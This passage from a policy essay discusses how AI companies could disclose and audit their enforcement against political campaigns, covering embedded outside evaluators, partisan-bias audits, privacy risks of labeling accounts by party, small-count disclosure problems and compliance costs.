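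The United States has no comparable requirement. OpenAI supports two federal bills that it says would advance transparency, but they cover deceptive AI content about candidates and guidance for election offices. As OpenAI describes them, neither would require companies to report the penalties they impose on campaigns.

### Safety evaluators inside the companies

AI companies have started letting outside safety evaluators work inside them. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced such arrangements in late 2026. Before that, outside groups had done similar work from outside the companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments, and both METR and Apollo Research had tested OpenAI's models.

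There's no public evidence that any embedded evaluator examines enforcement against campaigns. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments have focused on whether the company's models could cause catastrophic harm. That work is a good reason to have evaluators, and they shouldn't be diverted from it to count suspended campaign accounts.

The arrangement would suit political enforcement. A company could give similar access to a separate team that includes a statistician and election lawyers from both parties. Safety researchers who study models' internal workings could look for the cause of a partisan gap in refusals. But the team would need access to account records and appeals, which a safety evaluator may not have.

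The contract would also need to limit how long the company can delay a report. A delay can give the company time to fix a problem when the report is about a dangerous capability, but postponing a finding of partisan bias from October to December would leave the affected campaigns without a remedy until after the vote. The team should be able to tell both parties' committees about a confirmed problem within days, even if the full report comes later.

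### Objections to publishing more

Sorting accounts by party could expose users' politics. A list of Republican and Democratic users would be valuable to hackers, advertisers and officials looking for opponents. The company can avoid creating one by labeling only registered committees and vendors whose clients appear in public filings. An outside auditor can hold the labels and delete them after the audit. The results won't cover volunteers who campaign from personal accounts, but that seems better than building a database of ordinary people's political views.

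Small numbers can identify a campaign even without names. If a company reports that it closed one Democratic House campaign's account in a state with a single House seat, readers will know whose account it was. Hiding counts below ten helps only if readers can't work them out by subtraction. If a company reports 25 closures, 22 of them Republican, readers can tell that it closed three other accounts. Combining results from several states or elections usually solves this for the major parties but often won't for minor parties, whose results the company may have to give only to the auditor.

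Publishing more could also help violators. A campaign could learn from the sample report that it had about a one in three chance of breaking the rule undetected. The company should keep its detection thresholds and warning signs secret and publish the error rates after the election. Some campaigns would still use the figures to decide whether breaking the rule was worth the risk next time. But a vendor with many accounts can already learn roughly the same thing by breaking the rule and seeing which accounts are caught, and without the published figures, a rule-abiding campaign has no way to learn its risk of a wrongful penalty.

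Partisans will misuse raw ratios whatever the company does. Using the sample report, a Republican group could truthfully announce that the company penalized Republicans at a higher rate, even though Democrats received far more wrongful penalties. Publishing the error rates beside the penalty rates, with a sentence explaining the difference, would help reporters more than it would restrain campaigns. Publishing nothing doesn't prevent misleading claims either, because people then argue from screenshots.

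The blind review in the sample report would cover 2,220 accounts. At 20 minutes each, this would take about 740 hours, or 19 weeks of one person's work, plus the time to identify parties and recheck apparent violations. A company that bans millions of accounts can manage that. A small company may not be able to, so a law could exempt it or require less of it, as Brazil's does.

The greater harm may be to campaigns. Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU rather than comply with its political advertising regulation. An AI company facing expensive reporting duties could likewise ban all campaign use, which would be easier to explain but would hurt campaigns that can't afford human writers. Lawmakers can make this less likely by requiring a short standard table instead of a long compliance plan, and by applying the requirement whether or not a company allows campaign use.
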